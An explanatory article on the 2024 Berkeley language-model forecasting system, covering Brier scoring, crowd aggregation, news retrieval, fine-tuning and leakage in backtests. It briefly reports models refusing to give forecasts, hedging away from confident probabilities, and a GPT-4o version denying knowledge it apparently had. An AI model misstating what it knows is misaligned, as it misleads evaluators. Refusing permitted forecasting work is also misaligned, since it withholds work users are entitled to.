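# Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models: the 2024 Berkeley system and the dispute over superhuman AI forecasters

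## Forecasting questions, the human crowd and the Brier score

Judgmental forecasting means assigning a probability to a future event by weighing the available evidence, such as news reports, history, and how often similar events have happened. Statistical forecasting instead fits a model to a long series of past data, such as monthly inflation figures, and uses it to project future values. Statistical methods work well when data are plentiful and conditions change little. Court rulings and rocket launches usually have no such series, so people have to use judgment.

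*Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, February 2024) describes a system that forecasts events using language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The four UC Berkeley researchers tested it on 914 past questions from forecasting websites. Its accuracy came fairly close to that of the combined forecast of the sites' human users, but did not match it. How close it came depends on the kind of questions asked and how the forecasts are scored.

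One question in their collection, from the forecasting website Metaculus, is "Will Starship achieve liftoff before Monday, May 1st, 2023?" Starship is a SpaceX rocket. A short background text explains that SpaceX received its launch licence on April 14th, then called off an attempt on April 17th because of a frozen valve, and that its chief executive, Elon Musk, tweeted about trying again in a few days. Under the resolution criteria, the rules for settling the answer, the question resolves "yes" if the rocket leaves the launchpad intact and under its own power before 11:59 pm Eastern time on April 30th, whatever happens to it afterwards. The criteria are deliberately precise because a vague question leaves people arguing about who was right.

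Every question also has three dates. This one opened on April 17th (the begin date) and was due to stop taking forecasts on April 30th (the close date). Starship lifted off on April 20th, so that became the resolve date, the day the outcome was settled. Questions about whether something will happen by a deadline often end early, and when they do, the answer is yes.

### How a platform turns many forecasts into one

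Users of these sites submit probabilities and revise them as news comes in. Each site continually combines the probabilities into a single crowd forecast. The Starship forecast began at 72.5%, fell to 63% the next day and was 73.4% when the rocket flew.

Halawi and colleagues took questions from five platforms, and no two of them build this number in quite the same way:

- Metaculus takes a median (the middle value when all the forecasts stand in order) and gives recent forecasts more weight. A person's t-th forecast on a question has weight e^√t, so a fourth forecast counts about 2.7 times as much as a first.
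- Good Judgment Open uses only the most recent 40% of forecasts. Halawi and colleagues write that it takes their mean. Zou, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks*, write that it takes the median.
- INFER starts with the plain mean of everybody's forecasts and later leans towards people with good track records. Its website does not give the exact formula.
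- Manifold and Polymarket are prediction markets. Users bet on the outcome, and the price, between 0 and 1, is the crowd forecast. Someone who thinks an event is likelier than its price suggests has a reason to buy, which pushes the price up.

### The Brier score

Nobody can mark a forecast of 72.5% as simply right or wrong. What a scorer can do is measure how far it was from what happened. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, does this by writing the outcome *o* as 1 for yes and 0 for no, and squaring its distance from the forecast *f*:

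(f − o)²

Lower Brier scores are better. Starship did lift off, so the crowd's opening forecast scores (1 − 0.725)² ≈ 0.076. If the rocket had stayed on the ground until May, the same forecast would have scored 0.725² ≈ 0.526. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way, so 0.25 is a natural baseline for a forecaster who knows nothing. To judge a forecaster, you average the scores over many questions.

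Squaring the distance gives forecasters a reason to report the probability they actually believe. A simpler rule, which Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* brings up and rejects, is to use the probability given to the correct answer as the score, with higher being better. That rule rewards exaggeration. If a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance, reporting 70% scores 0.58 on average (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), while reporting 100% scores 0.70. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, the honest 70% does better, averaging 0.21 against 0.30 for the exaggerated 100%.

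This holds for any probability. If the true chance is *p*, the expected Brier score of a forecast *f* is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first term on the right is zero only when f = p, so the best policy is to report exactly what you believe. Statisticians call a rule with this property strictly proper.

No amount of skill removes the second term. Even a perfect forecaster scores 0.25 on a fair coin toss, and about 0.05 on average on an event with a true chance of 95%. Brier scores therefore depend heavily on how hard the questions are, and two forecasters' scores are comparable only if they answered the same ones. In the raw data that Halawi and colleagues collected, the crowd forecast averaged 0.079 on INFER and 0.158 on Polymarket, but the questions were different, so the gap doesn't mean INFER's users are twice as good.

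### Why the crowd is hard to beat

*Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) about using crowdsourced forecasting*, from ARLIS, a research laboratory at the University of Maryland, gives an example in which three people put the chance that the 2022 Olympics would be cancelled at 80%, 65% and 90%. Their consensus is the average, about 78%. The Games went ahead, so the three would have had Brier scores of 0.640, 0.423 and 0.810, which average 0.624. The consensus would have scored 0.614.

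The consensus was badly wrong but still did better than its typical member. With squared errors, the score of an averaged forecast always equals the average of the individual scores minus the variance of the forecasts, a measure of how spread out they are (here about 0.011). Averaging therefore improves on the average individual score unless everyone agrees. Medians and market prices don't follow this identity exactly, but individual errors also cancel in them.

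The arithmetic doesn't guarantee that the crowd will beat its best member. The person who said 65% beat the consensus comfortably, but it is hard to know beforehand who the best forecaster will be. In *wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best of the best*, a Metaculus employee tested whether past records help, by ranking forecasters on them and combining the forecasts of only the top 5, 10 and so on up to 30. On questions with at least 100 forecasters, the full crowd beat these smaller groups on average. Even excluding the lowest-ranked forecasters made the combined forecast slightly worse.

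Some of the crowd's advantage may come only from having more recent forecasts, since a handful of experts let theirs go out of date while someone among hundreds of people is always updating. One reader of the analysis also pointed to a 2014 study by Mannes, covering 90 data sets, in which a select crowd did slightly better. So it would be too strong to say that crowds always beat experts. Still, matching the crowd is much harder than matching an ordinary user.

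Metaculus also computes a harder benchmark, the "Metaculus Prediction", which gives more weight to people with good records and pushes the result towards 0 or 1. In the employee's analysis, it mostly beat the ordinary crowd forecast. Halawi and colleagues compared their system with the ordinary crowd forecast.

### Calibration and accuracy

Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and so on for other probabilities. Calibration matters to anyone who acts on a forecast, but it isn't enough by itself. Around 37% of the questions in the Berkeley test resolved yes, so a forecaster who answered 37% to every question would be almost perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts would be useless. Their Brier score would be 0.234, because the score penalises both bad calibration and a failure to tell likely events from unlikely ones.

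Accuracy is a cruder measure because it rounds each forecast to yes or no and counts how many were right. Forecasts of 51% and 99% on Starship would have counted the same. Accuracy can also make a forecaster with no skill look good. About 62% of the Berkeley test questions resolved no, so answering "no" every time would be right that often, but its Brier score would be 0.37, much worse than answering 50% every time.

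### From a safety agenda to a benchmark

The Berkeley project grew out of an argument about AI safety. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) argued that even a reliable AI system can be dangerous if the institutions in charge of it make poor decisions. They compared AI to nuclear weapons, which were reliable but nearly led to catastrophe several times during the Cold War because of misunderstanding and political turmoil. They wanted tools to help political leaders and military command centres judge what is likely to happen. Software might take in more information than people can, work faster and be less partisan. Jacob Steinhardt, the senior researcher on the 2024 Berkeley paper, also co-authored the 2021 paper.

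They also suggested testing whether a system given only the data from before a pivotal historical event could predict that event. They worried that people would rely on such a tool too much, or take bigger risks because they had it.

Zou and colleagues, again including Steinhardt, built that kind of test in 2022. Their benchmark, Autocast, has 6,707 questions from Metaculus, Good Judgment Open and CSET Foretell (the forerunner of INFER). It also includes more than 200 gigabytes of news articles sorted by date, so that a model can be limited to what had appeared by a given day. The best model read the ten most relevant articles for each question and got 65.4% of the true/false questions right. The crowd got 92.4%, or 92.8% in the version that Halawi and colleagues quote. The same model had a calibration error of 40%, against 8% for the crowd.

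The crowd's 92% accuracy comes from the last crowd forecast before each question closed, when the answer is often nearly obvious. In the 2024 paper, the crowd's accuracy is only 77.0%, on newer questions and averaged over several dates in each question's life. The authors attribute the drop to harder questions, but the earlier dates probably explain part of it. The models' figures aren't directly comparable across the two papers either. Zou and colleagues added a negated copy of every true/false question, so always answering "no" earns 50%, not 62%. The 65.4% on Autocast is therefore further above mindless guessing than it looks next to the 71.5% the Berkeley system later reached.

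Zou and colleagues acknowledged limits to what forecasting can do for safety. Tournaments refine probabilities for events that people already have in mind, roughly those between 5% and 95%, but help little with rare disasters or dangers nobody has thought to ask about. Leaders may also treat a 3% chance as "never" or use uncertainty as an excuse to wait. Better forecasting could also make AI systems more powerful in general, and they wrote that safety researchers should stop working on forecasting if this proved hard to avoid.

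*AutoCast++* (Yan, Seraj and colleagues, 2023) raised the best true/false score on the benchmark to 67.9%, mainly by having GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, pick out the relevant articles and summarise them. The smallest model in the study, with a fourteenth as many parameters as the largest, still scored 66.7%, so the text a model was given seems to have mattered more than the model's size.

### Fourteen models without the news

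By 2024, newer language models had trained on text from after 2022, so they might have already learned the outcomes of Autocast's questions. Halawi and colleagues compiled a newer collection that extended into 2024, and tested only on the 914 questions in it that opened after June 1st, 2023. They first measured how well existing models did on those questions without help.

The Berkeley researchers gave 14 models the question, its background, its resolution criteria and its dates, but no news articles. One prompt asked only for a number, while the other, a scratchpad prompt, told the model to write reasons for no and for yes, weigh them and then give a probability. The models sometimes replied that they didn't know, so the researchers chose the version of the scratchpad prompt that produced the fewest refusals.

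These are Brier scores for eight of the 14:

| Model | Number only | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-1106-Preview | 0.208 | 0.209 |
| GPT-4-0613 | 0.219 | 0.222 |
| Claude 2.1 | 0.220 | 0.215 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.226 | 0.268 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.243 | 0.230 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo-1106 | 0.274 | 0.261 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.283 | 0.282 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.353 | 0.264 |

The crowd's Brier score was 0.149. Most of the models scored about 0.25 or higher, which is no better than always answering 50%. Having the models write out their reasons greatly improved the smallest Llama's very poor score, worsened the mid-sized Llama's and barely changed GPT-4's.

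All of these models are long out of date, and even the best of them was less impressive than a comparison with 0.25 suggests. Halawi and colleagues also scored a baseline that ignores the question and forecasts how often questions on that platform resolve yes, which got 0.22. Only the GPT-4 and Claude models did about as well or better, and GPT-4-1106-Preview's lead of 0.012 over that baseline is roughly the margin of error on its score.

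A perfectly calibrated forecaster who only ever said 30% or 70% would score 0.21, about the same as the best model. To match the crowd's 0.149, the forecaster would have to say about 18% or 82% every time and still be perfectly calibrated.

Part of that gap reflects the crowd's access to newer information rather than better judgment. The prompts gave the date a question opened as today's date, and the models' only recent information was the background text. The crowd's score also covers later dates, when its members had been reading the news for days or weeks.

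## How the system turns a question into a probability

To close this gap, Halawi and colleagues built a system that searches for recent news, has language models write out their reasoning about it, and combines six forecasts into one. One of their test questions asked whether Kevin McCarthy, who had recently lost his position as Speaker, would resign from the US House of Representatives by November 30th, 2023. For each test question, the system made forecasts as of up to five dates, each time searching only for articles published by that date. Its last forecast on McCarthy was as of November 30th, the day of the deadline.

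### Finding and filtering the news

At first, the researchers asked GPT-4 to write search queries for each question, but the queries tended to miss factors that matter indirectly. For an election, they would cover polls but not campaign finances or the state of the economy. The researchers therefore added a second prompt, which tells the model to break the question into sub-questions and write queries for those. The two prompts worked about equally well and produced quite different queries, so the system uses both. GPT-4 writes six queries, and the system also searches for the text of the question.

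The system sends each query to Google News and to NewsCatcher, a news search service, and takes the top ten English-language articles from each. The researchers chose these two from five services in a trial with 24 open questions, in which GPT-4 rated how relevant the results were.

The search can return more than 50 articles, many of them irrelevant. GPT-3.5, a cheaper model, rates each one from 1 (irrelevant) to 6 (most relevant), and the system drops those rated below 4. GPT-3.5 receives only the title and the first 250 words, which cuts the cost by about 70%. Titles alone would cost even less, but some pages are behind a paywall or fail to load, so an article with a promising title may contain only an error message.

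To check this shortcut, the researchers took 169 articles and treated GPT-4's ratings of the full texts as correct. GPT-3.5 found 73% of the relevant articles, and 65% of the articles it kept were relevant. The researchers describe both figures as high, although the filter still makes many mistakes. Missing some relevant articles may not matter much when several newspapers report the same facts.

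GPT-3.5 then shortens each remaining article to at most 100 words and is told to keep any detail that could help with the question. The system passes the 15 most relevant summaries to the next step. The researchers chose 15 after trying different numbers on a validation set of 840 questions kept separate from the final test, though 20 summaries did about as well. The wording of the summarisation prompt also mattered, since the best of five versions had a Brier score of 0.193 and the second best had 0.201.

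### Reasoning from the summaries

The researchers also wrote 15 scratchpad prompts and compared them on the validation set. The best one gives the model the question, its background, its resolution criteria, its dates and the summaries. It then tells the model to:

1. restate the question in more detail;
2. give reasons why the answer might be no, and rate how strong they are;
3. do the same for yes;
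4. weigh the reasons against each other;
5. give an initial probability;
6. consider whether that probability is too confident or not confident enough, and how often events of this kind happen (the base rate);
7. give a final probability.

Some of these steps respond to mistakes in the earlier tests without news, where models sometimes misunderstood the question or were overconfident.

On the McCarthy question, the model's strongest reasons for no were that he hadn't made a final decision and that nothing pointed to an imminent resignation. Its reasons for yes included his hints that he wanted to leave. It settled on 20%, while the crowd was already down to 1%, and McCarthy did not resign by the deadline. The search had worked well, finding articles from that same day reporting that he had made no announcement, but the model didn't conclude that a resignation in the few hours left was very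 unlikely.

The system erred in the opposite direction on a question about whether *Barbie* would earn at least twice as much as *Oppenheimer*. Its search found projections that *Barbie* would earn more on its opening weekend, and the model treated them as actual results. It gave a probability of 95%, compared with the crowd's 73%, and the answer turned out to be no. It isn't clear that more news would have fixed either mistake.

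Both answers came from a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had fine-tuned, or trained further, on examples of forecasting. This model gets the question and the summaries but no step-by-step instructions. Its McCarthy answer still follows the seven steps because it learned the pattern in training. On a question about whether Israel would attack Iran, it drew up a decision tree, a method from one of the other prompts.

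### Averaging six forecasts

Three of the six forecasts come from GPT-4-1106-Preview, which answers once with each of the three best scratchpad prompts. The other three come from the fine-tuned GPT-4-0613, an older model. It gets the same input each time, but its answers vary because it generates text with some randomness.

The system combines the six forecasts using what the researchers call a trimmed mean. A trimmed mean normally discards the highest and lowest values. Because there were so few forecasts, the researchers instead chose to halve the weight of the one furthest from the median and divide the removed weight equally among the other five.

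Suppose the forecasts are 10%, 15%, 20%, 20%, 25% and 60%. Their median is 20%, so 60% is the outlier. Each forecast starts with a weight of 1/6, or 10/60. The outlier's weight falls to 5/60 and the others rise to 11/60 each, which gives

(11/60)(0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20 + 0.20 + 0.25) + (5/60)(0.60) = 0.215

The combined forecast is 21.5%, compared with 25% for the plain mean. The outlier still counts, just less than before.

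The choice of averaging method made almost no difference. On the validation set, the trimmed mean scored 0.1649, the median 0.1651 and the plain mean 0.1656, while the individual forecasts averaged 0.1676. The researchers also tried showing all six answers to GPT-4 and asking it for a combined forecast, but that scored 0.1691, slightly worse than the average individual forecast.

### Training on forecasts that beat the crowd

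Halawi and colleagues had language models make many forecasts on older questions with known answers, then fine-tuned GPT-4-0613 on a selection of the good ones. They used model-written forecasts because there is little high-quality human reasoning to train on, and they warn that training a model directly on outcomes can lead to poor calibration.

For each question and date, the researchers collected two sets of articles, tried four scratchpad prompts on each set, and ran every combination on both GPT-4-1106-Preview and Anthropic's Claude 2.1. This produced 16 candidate forecasts. They kept a candidate only if it had a better Brier score than the crowd and was within 0.15 of the crowd forecast.

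Suppose the crowd's forecast is 0.60 and the event happens, so the crowd scores (1 − 0.60)² = 0.16. A candidate forecast of 0.70 gets a better score, 0.09, and is close enough to the crowd to keep. The fine-tuned model then learns to reproduce the candidate's reasoning but to end with 0.65, the average of the two forecasts. A candidate of 0.80 scores better still, at 0.04, but the researchers discard it because it is 0.20 away from the crowd.

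Selecting forecasts after the outcome is known can reward overconfidence, so the system discards some that beat the crowd. If an event really had a 60% chance, a reckless forecaster who said 95% would beat the crowd 60% of the time. Keeping only the forecasts that beat the crowd would remove the failures from the training data, and the model would learn that 95% was a good answer. The 0.15 limit excludes the most extreme of these forecasts, and the averaging moves the rest halfway back toward the crowd's.

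But the same rule keeps the model's forecasts close to the crowd's. A training target is never more than 0.075 from the crowd forecast, so the model mostly learns to give the crowd's number, shifted slightly towards what happened. It doesn't see the crowd forecast when it makes its own, but none of its training examples disagree strongly with the crowd. The researchers call their method self-supervised because language models write all the reasoning, though it still relies on human forecasts for every question.

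The models generated 73,632 candidates, of which 13,253 (18%) qualified. To save money, the researchers used only the 6,000 most recent. They would have preferred to use the newer GPT-4-1106-Preview, but it wasn't available for fine-tuning.

The total doesn't quite fit the paper's description. It is exactly 16 times 4,602, the combined number of training questions (3,762) and validation questions (840). This suggests that the researchers generated candidates for one date per question and included the validation questions, although the paper describes using several dates and only the training questions. If so, the fine-tuned model may have trained on some of the validation questions, which would inflate its validation scores. The final test would be unaffected, since all its questions opened later.

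### What each part contributed

The researchers removed or replaced parts of the system and ran the test again:

| Forecasting models | News retrieval | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Full system (fine-tuned GPT-4-0613 and GPT-4-1106-Preview) | Yes | 0.179 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4-1106-Preview | Yes | 0.181 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4-0613 alone | Yes | 0.182 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 alone | Yes | 0.183 |
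| GPT-4-1106-Preview alone, no fine-tuning | Yes | 0.186 |
| GPT-4-1106-Preview alone, no fine-tuning | No | 0.206 |

Most of the improvement came from the news, and the elaborate prompts achieved very little on their own. Without retrieval or fine-tuning, the system scored 0.206, while the same model scored 0.208 when simply asked for a number. Adding news lowered the score by 0.020, and adding the fine-tuned model lowered it by another 0.007. The standard errors are 0.002 to 0.003, and the researchers say these are probably too small, so the differences among the first four rows don't mean much.

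The 0.007 difference may understate what fine-tuning can do. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4-0613 was the weaker of the two GPT-4 models, and its knowledge ended in September 2021. After fine-tuning, it did at least as well as the newer model. GPT-3.5 was even weaker before fine-tuning, but it trained on all 13,253 examples, more than twice as many as GPT-4-0613, so the near tie between them doesn't show that the choice of model is unimportant. The researchers report no test of a fine-tuned model without news, so it's unclear how much fine-tuning would help on its own.

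### What later systems kept and replaced

The Berkeley system writes all its search queries before it reads any articles. If an article mentions an upcoming court hearing, the system can't look up the hearing. Many newer systems use agents, which are models that search, read the results and decide what to search for next. *Reasoning and Tools for Human-Level Forecasting* (Hsieh, Fu and Chen, 2024) described an early agent, also from Berkeley, that could run numerical simulations too. The agent in *AlphaBet* (2026) can run Python code. Its instructions still start with working out exactly what would resolve the question, much like the first step of the Berkeley system's prompt.

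*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) compared the two ways of searching on a benchmark called ForecastBench. Without search, the model scored 0.123. With the better of two search services, three queries written in advance improved the score to 0.117, and letting the model search as it went improved it to 0.114. With the other service, the scores were 0.122 and 0.118. Letting the model search as it went worked better with both services, but using the better service helped at least as much.

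They also ran several agents on each question and combined the results. Like the Berkeley researchers, they found that a language model asked to merge the forecasts did worse than a simple average, because it gave too much weight to outliers. They had more success with a supervisor model that looked for points on which the agents disagreed and ran extra searches to settle them.

Halawi and colleagues found that language models' forecasts were too close to 50%, so their last step pushes them further away with Platt scaling, which adjusts the odds. For example, squaring the odds would turn the 20% forecast on McCarthy (odds of 1 to 4) into about 6% (1 to 16). Other standard corrections they had tried didn't help.

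Fine-tuning has a more mixed record. In *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a guest post for the AI company Thinking Machines, the forecasting company Mantic writes that the most successful approach in tournaments had been an off-the-shelf model with a specialised way of gathering information. As far as Mantic knew, nobody had trained those models for forecasting.

Researchers who train forecasters now often use reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training reinforces those that earn a high reward. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) based the reward on the Brier score, which compares each forecast with what happened. This avoids the hindsight problem because failures count too, so exaggerated forecasts earn less on average than honest ones. Their fairly small model read news headlines collected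 in advance. Training lowered its Brier score by about 0.02 to 0.19 (lower is better) and improved its calibration. Polymarket's price scored 0.151 on the same questions.

Training on outcomes also removes the need for a crowd forecast. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) therefore generates training questions from news articles, and *FutureWorld* (2026) trains agents on events that haven't happened yet. But some newer work relies on crowd forecasts even more than the Berkeley system did. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) uses the Polymarket price as its training target.

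In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a model to choose its own searches, up to three per question, with a reward based on the Brier score of its final forecast. After training on about 2,100 Polymarket questions, it scored 0.254 on 265 new ones, just ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.256, at about 5% of the cost. The researchers present this as beating the frontier models they tested, but a lead of 0.002 on 265 questions is tiny, and always answering 50% would have scored better, at 0.25. The researchers had made the questions harder by leaving out those on which the market was nearly certain, but the market price still scored 0.189.

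Training improved the model's calibration, reducing the calibration error from 0.185 to 0.128. Learning to search probably wasn't the main reason, because calibration improved by a similar proportion in a run without search. The model may also have had too little to read. In one example, about whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by the end of June 2026, the filter against leaked answers blocked two pages the model tried to open. One of the few articles it found was from August 2024.

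## Testing on past questions: guards against leaked answers, and the score against the crowd

The safest way to test a forecasting system is to record its forecasts and wait for the outcomes, but that can take months or years. Halawi and colleagues instead ran a backtest, in which they gave the system questions that had already resolved and tried to show it only information available on an earlier date. Backtests are quick, but any later information that leaks in makes the system look better than it is.

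The researchers collected 50,343 questions, removed those that were vague, personal or had attracted little activity, and kept 5,516 with yes/no answers. The 3,762 training and 840 validation questions had all resolved before June 1, 2023, and the 914 test questions all opened after it. The researchers dropped any question that was open on that date, so the system couldn't learn test answers from its training questions. About 65% of the test questions came from Manifold and Polymarket, and only four came from INFER.

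### What the models already knew

The split only works if the language models' training data ended before June 2023. Two of the system's models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4-0613, have a knowledge cut-off of September 2021. For the third, GPT-4-1106-Preview, the appendix of the published paper gives two different cut-offs, April 2023 in a table and December 2023 in the text. If December were right, the model's training data could have included the answers to many of the test questions.

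The December cut-off must be a mistake, because OpenAI released the model on November 6th, 2023, but that doesn't prove that April is right. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers publish cut-offs to tell users when answers become unreliable, not to guarantee that a model knows nothing later. Only the release date is a firm limit on what the model could know, and it doesn't rule out leaked answers in the first five months of the test period.

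Halawi and colleagues therefore asked the models about 20 major events from June to September 2023. The models either said they didn't know or made up an answer. As a check, the researchers asked GPT-4-1106-Preview about 20 events from around the end of 2022, such as the World Cup final, and it answered them all correctly.

This is reassuring, but 20 questions is a small test. A model that could recall 10% of such events would still miss all 20 about one time in eight. Models can also deny having information that they do have. Paleka and colleagues asked a version of GPT-4o, with a stated cut-off of October 2023, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had met that year. It replied that it had no record of a meeting. When they told it that its cut-off was November, it correctly answered November 15th. They add that it may have guessed, because in October the press was already discussing a meeting.

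The models' scores without news are stronger evidence against leaked answers. GPT-4-1106-Preview scored only 0.011 better than GPT-4-0613, whose cut-off was almost two years before the test began. If the newer model had remembered many of the answers, it should have done far better.

Even a vague memory would have helped a lot, according to Zhang and Stadie (2026) in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*. Suppose that, without leaked information, a model would forecast a 40% chance of something that then happened, which scores 0.36. If a half-remembered news story moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the score falls to 0.09, which cuts the error by three quarters.

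They also show that a common check for leakage, comparing a model's scores before and after its cut-off, doesn't work. A model's training data legitimately contains more information about the period near its cut-off, so its forecasts get worse for later questions even when nothing has leaked. Four of the five leading models they tested failed the check on questions that had all resolved after their cut-offs.

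Still, testing only on events after the model's training cut-off is one of the stricter designs. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) contrasts the Berkeley test with studies that use earlier events and rely on a prompt to stop the model from drawing on what it knows.

### Five dates for each question

The retrieval dates, the simulated dates of the system's forecasts, follow a formula. The *k*th date, for *k* from 1 to 5, is

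begin + (close − begin − 1)^(k/5)

where the bracket counts days. For a question that is due to stay open for 70 days, the bracket is 69, and the dates fall about 2, 5, 13, 30 and 69 days after opening. Most of the dates come early because questions often attract the most activity just after they open, and because some close dates are much later than they need to be. The researchers then removed any date after the question had resolved, which left 86% of them. They averaged the scores over each question's dates, and then over all questions.

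Spacing the dates evenly between the day a question opened and the day it resolved would have been simpler and given every question five dates, but it would have leaked information about the answer. The Starship question resolved yes three days after it opened, so evenly spaced dates would all have fallen within those three days. If the rocket had stayed on the ground, they would have stretched over two weeks. A cluster of early dates would therefore have been a sign that the answer was yes. Under the schedule the researchers used, a date's presence in the test shows only that the question was still open, which a real forecaster would have known.

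When choosing prompts and settings, the researchers went against their own advice by using a single date halfway between each question's opening and resolution. They did this only on the validation questions, so it didn't directly affect the test.

### Questions that give away their own answers

A question's presence in a backtest can also reveal its answer. Paleka and colleagues give the example of testing a model in 2025 on whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question could only have resolved by 2025 if the answer was no.

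The Berkeley dataset includes the question "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" The dataset's test questions had all resolved by January 2024, and a question like this can resolve that early only if the answer is yes. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in the dataset resolved early in this way.

The system could exploit this directly only with the information that it was in a backtest, which its prompts don't include. But it might have learned the pattern through fine-tuning, because the training questions had also all resolved, and the answer to those with deadlines far in the future would mostly have been yes.

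The effect on the overall score is probably small. If the system had scored a perfect 0 instead of 0.25 on 3.8% of the questions, its average would have improved by about 0.01. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge they have no proof that the flaws they describe inflated anyone's results.

### Articles from after the forecast date

The system limited its news searches by date. It read pages linked in a question's background text only if they were on an approved list of news sites and had a publication date in the right range. The researchers excluded links from comment sections because people may have posted them after the outcome was known.

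Publication dates are not always reliable, though. Paleka and colleagues found a page dated January 2024 that mentioned the Nobel Peace Prize announced that October. Search engines can also leak information through their rankings. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which most people hadn't heard of until the pandemic.

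El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, measured how often date-filtered searches leak answers. They took 393 resolved Metaculus questions, searched Google for pages dated before each question opened, and had a language model check about 100 pages per question. For 41% of the questions, at least one page directly revealed the answer. One such page was a 2016 article on North Korean missiles with a sidebar about a launch in December 2023.

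They then had a model forecast 93 questions for which the search had found such a page. It scored 0.108 when it read the pages that strongly leaked the answer and 0.242 when it read only clean ones.

El Lahib and colleagues didn't test the Berkeley system, so their results show a risk but not the size of any error. The Berkeley test may well have had less leakage, because the system searched news services, not the whole web, and used at most 15 articles per forecast. Its searches also took place within months of the events, so pages had less time to change. In the audit, 46% of pages for questions from 2021 contained later information, compared with 27% for questions from 2025.

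The Berkeley scores also show that leaked articles can't have helped much. Adding news improved GPT-4-1106-Preview's score by only 0.020, and some of that must have come from legitimate reporting. In the audit, pages that leaked answers improved the score by more than 0.13.

Other studies suggest that leakage depends heavily on the search service and on any extra filtering. In *ForecastGym* (2026), Google's Gemini scored an implausibly good 0.080 using date-filtered results from one service. That service gave no date for 61% of its results, and its filter let them through. But *OracleProto* (2026) found leaks in only 1.37% of the results that passed its filter. Alur and colleagues estimated a leak rate of about 1.65% for their system and found no material effect on its scores.

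### The score against the crowd

On the full test, the system's Brier score was 0.179 and the crowd's was 0.149. Without news, the best model had scored 0.208, so the system closed about half of the gap. The researchers also looked at three situations in which they expected it to do well:

| Forecasts included | System | Crowd | System and crowd averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.179 | 0.149 | 0.146 |
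| Crowd forecast between 30% and 70% | 0.238 | 0.240 | 0.233 |
| First three retrieval dates | 0.186 | 0.162 | 0.159 |
| At least five relevant articles | 0.175 | 0.142 | 0.140 |
| All three conditions | 0.240 | 0.247 | 0.237 |

The gap was 0.045 on Polymarket, 0.030 on Metaculus and 0.019 on Manifold. The system beat the crowd on INFER, but on only four questions, which is very little evidence. By topic, it nearly matched the crowd on sports (0.175 against 0.171) and did much worse on arts and recreation (0.221 against 0.146).

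The researchers describe the system as well calibrated, with a calibration error of 0.42 against the crowd's 0.38. Errors that large would mean both were very badly calibrated. But the figures are close to the square roots of the two Brier scores (0.423 and 0.386), so they may measure overall error instead of calibration. The paper's calibration plots are better evidence that the system is well calibrated.

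### Forecasting only when the crowd is unsure

The paper's abstract says that the system surpasses the crowd "in some settings". This refers mainly to the selective setting in the last row of the table, where the system forecasts only when all three conditions hold. They hold for 22% of the forecasts. The researchers argue that human forecasters also choose which questions to answer and when.

The system's win is not very impressive. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, and neither the system nor the crowd did much better. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who only said 40% or 60% would score 0.24, the same as the system. The lead of 0.007 is also small relative to the standard errors, which are 0.005 for the system and 0.004 for the crowd. The researchers call the win significant because it exceeds 1.5 standard errors, but the usual threshold is about 2, and they say their standard errors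 are probably too small.

The selective rule also needs the crowd's forecast as an input, so a system used this way can't replace the crowd. Because the rule picks questions where the crowd is unsure, it leaves out those where the crowd was confident and right.

The researchers found these conditions on the validation questions, where the system's advantage looked much bigger. When the crowd's forecast on those questions was between 30% and 70%, the system scored 0.199 and the crowd scored 0.246. On the test questions, that lead of 0.047 shrank to 0.002.

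One likely reason is that the validation questions were much less protected against leakage, which makes the weaker test results more trustworthy. The validation questions had resolved before June 2023, and GPT-4-1106-Preview's knowledge ran until April of that year. When the researchers asked it for the outcomes of the training and validation questions, it gave the right answer for 39% of those about politics, though some may have been guesses.

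### Adding the system to the crowd

Averaging the system's forecast with the crowd's gave a better score than the crowd alone in every row of the table. For the full test, the researchers gave the crowd four times as much weight as the system, a ratio they had chosen on the validation set. With that weighting, a crowd forecast of 60% and a system forecast of 40% combine to 56%. The other rows use an unweighted average.

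The improvement on the full test, from 0.149 to 0.146, is small. The system's reading of the news probably added something the crowd had missed. The improvement doesn't seem to come merely from pulling the crowd's forecasts towards the middle, since mixing in GPT-4's forecasts without news gave 0.150, slightly worse than the crowd alone. A forecaster can be worse than the crowd and still improve the combined forecast, as long as it makes different mistakes.

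### Why the system fell behind

Almost all of the system's deficit comes from questions on which the crowd was fairly sure. When the crowd's forecast was between 30% and 70%, about half the time, the two scored about the same. The overall averages imply that on the other half the system scored roughly 0.12 and the crowd roughly 0.05.

Halawi and colleagues suggest that the system hedges, avoiding probabilities near 0 and 1 even when the evidence is decisive. Their example is its 20% forecast on Kevin McCarthy's resignation. They think the hedging may be a side effect of safety training, which teaches models to be cautious, but they didn't test this hypothesis.

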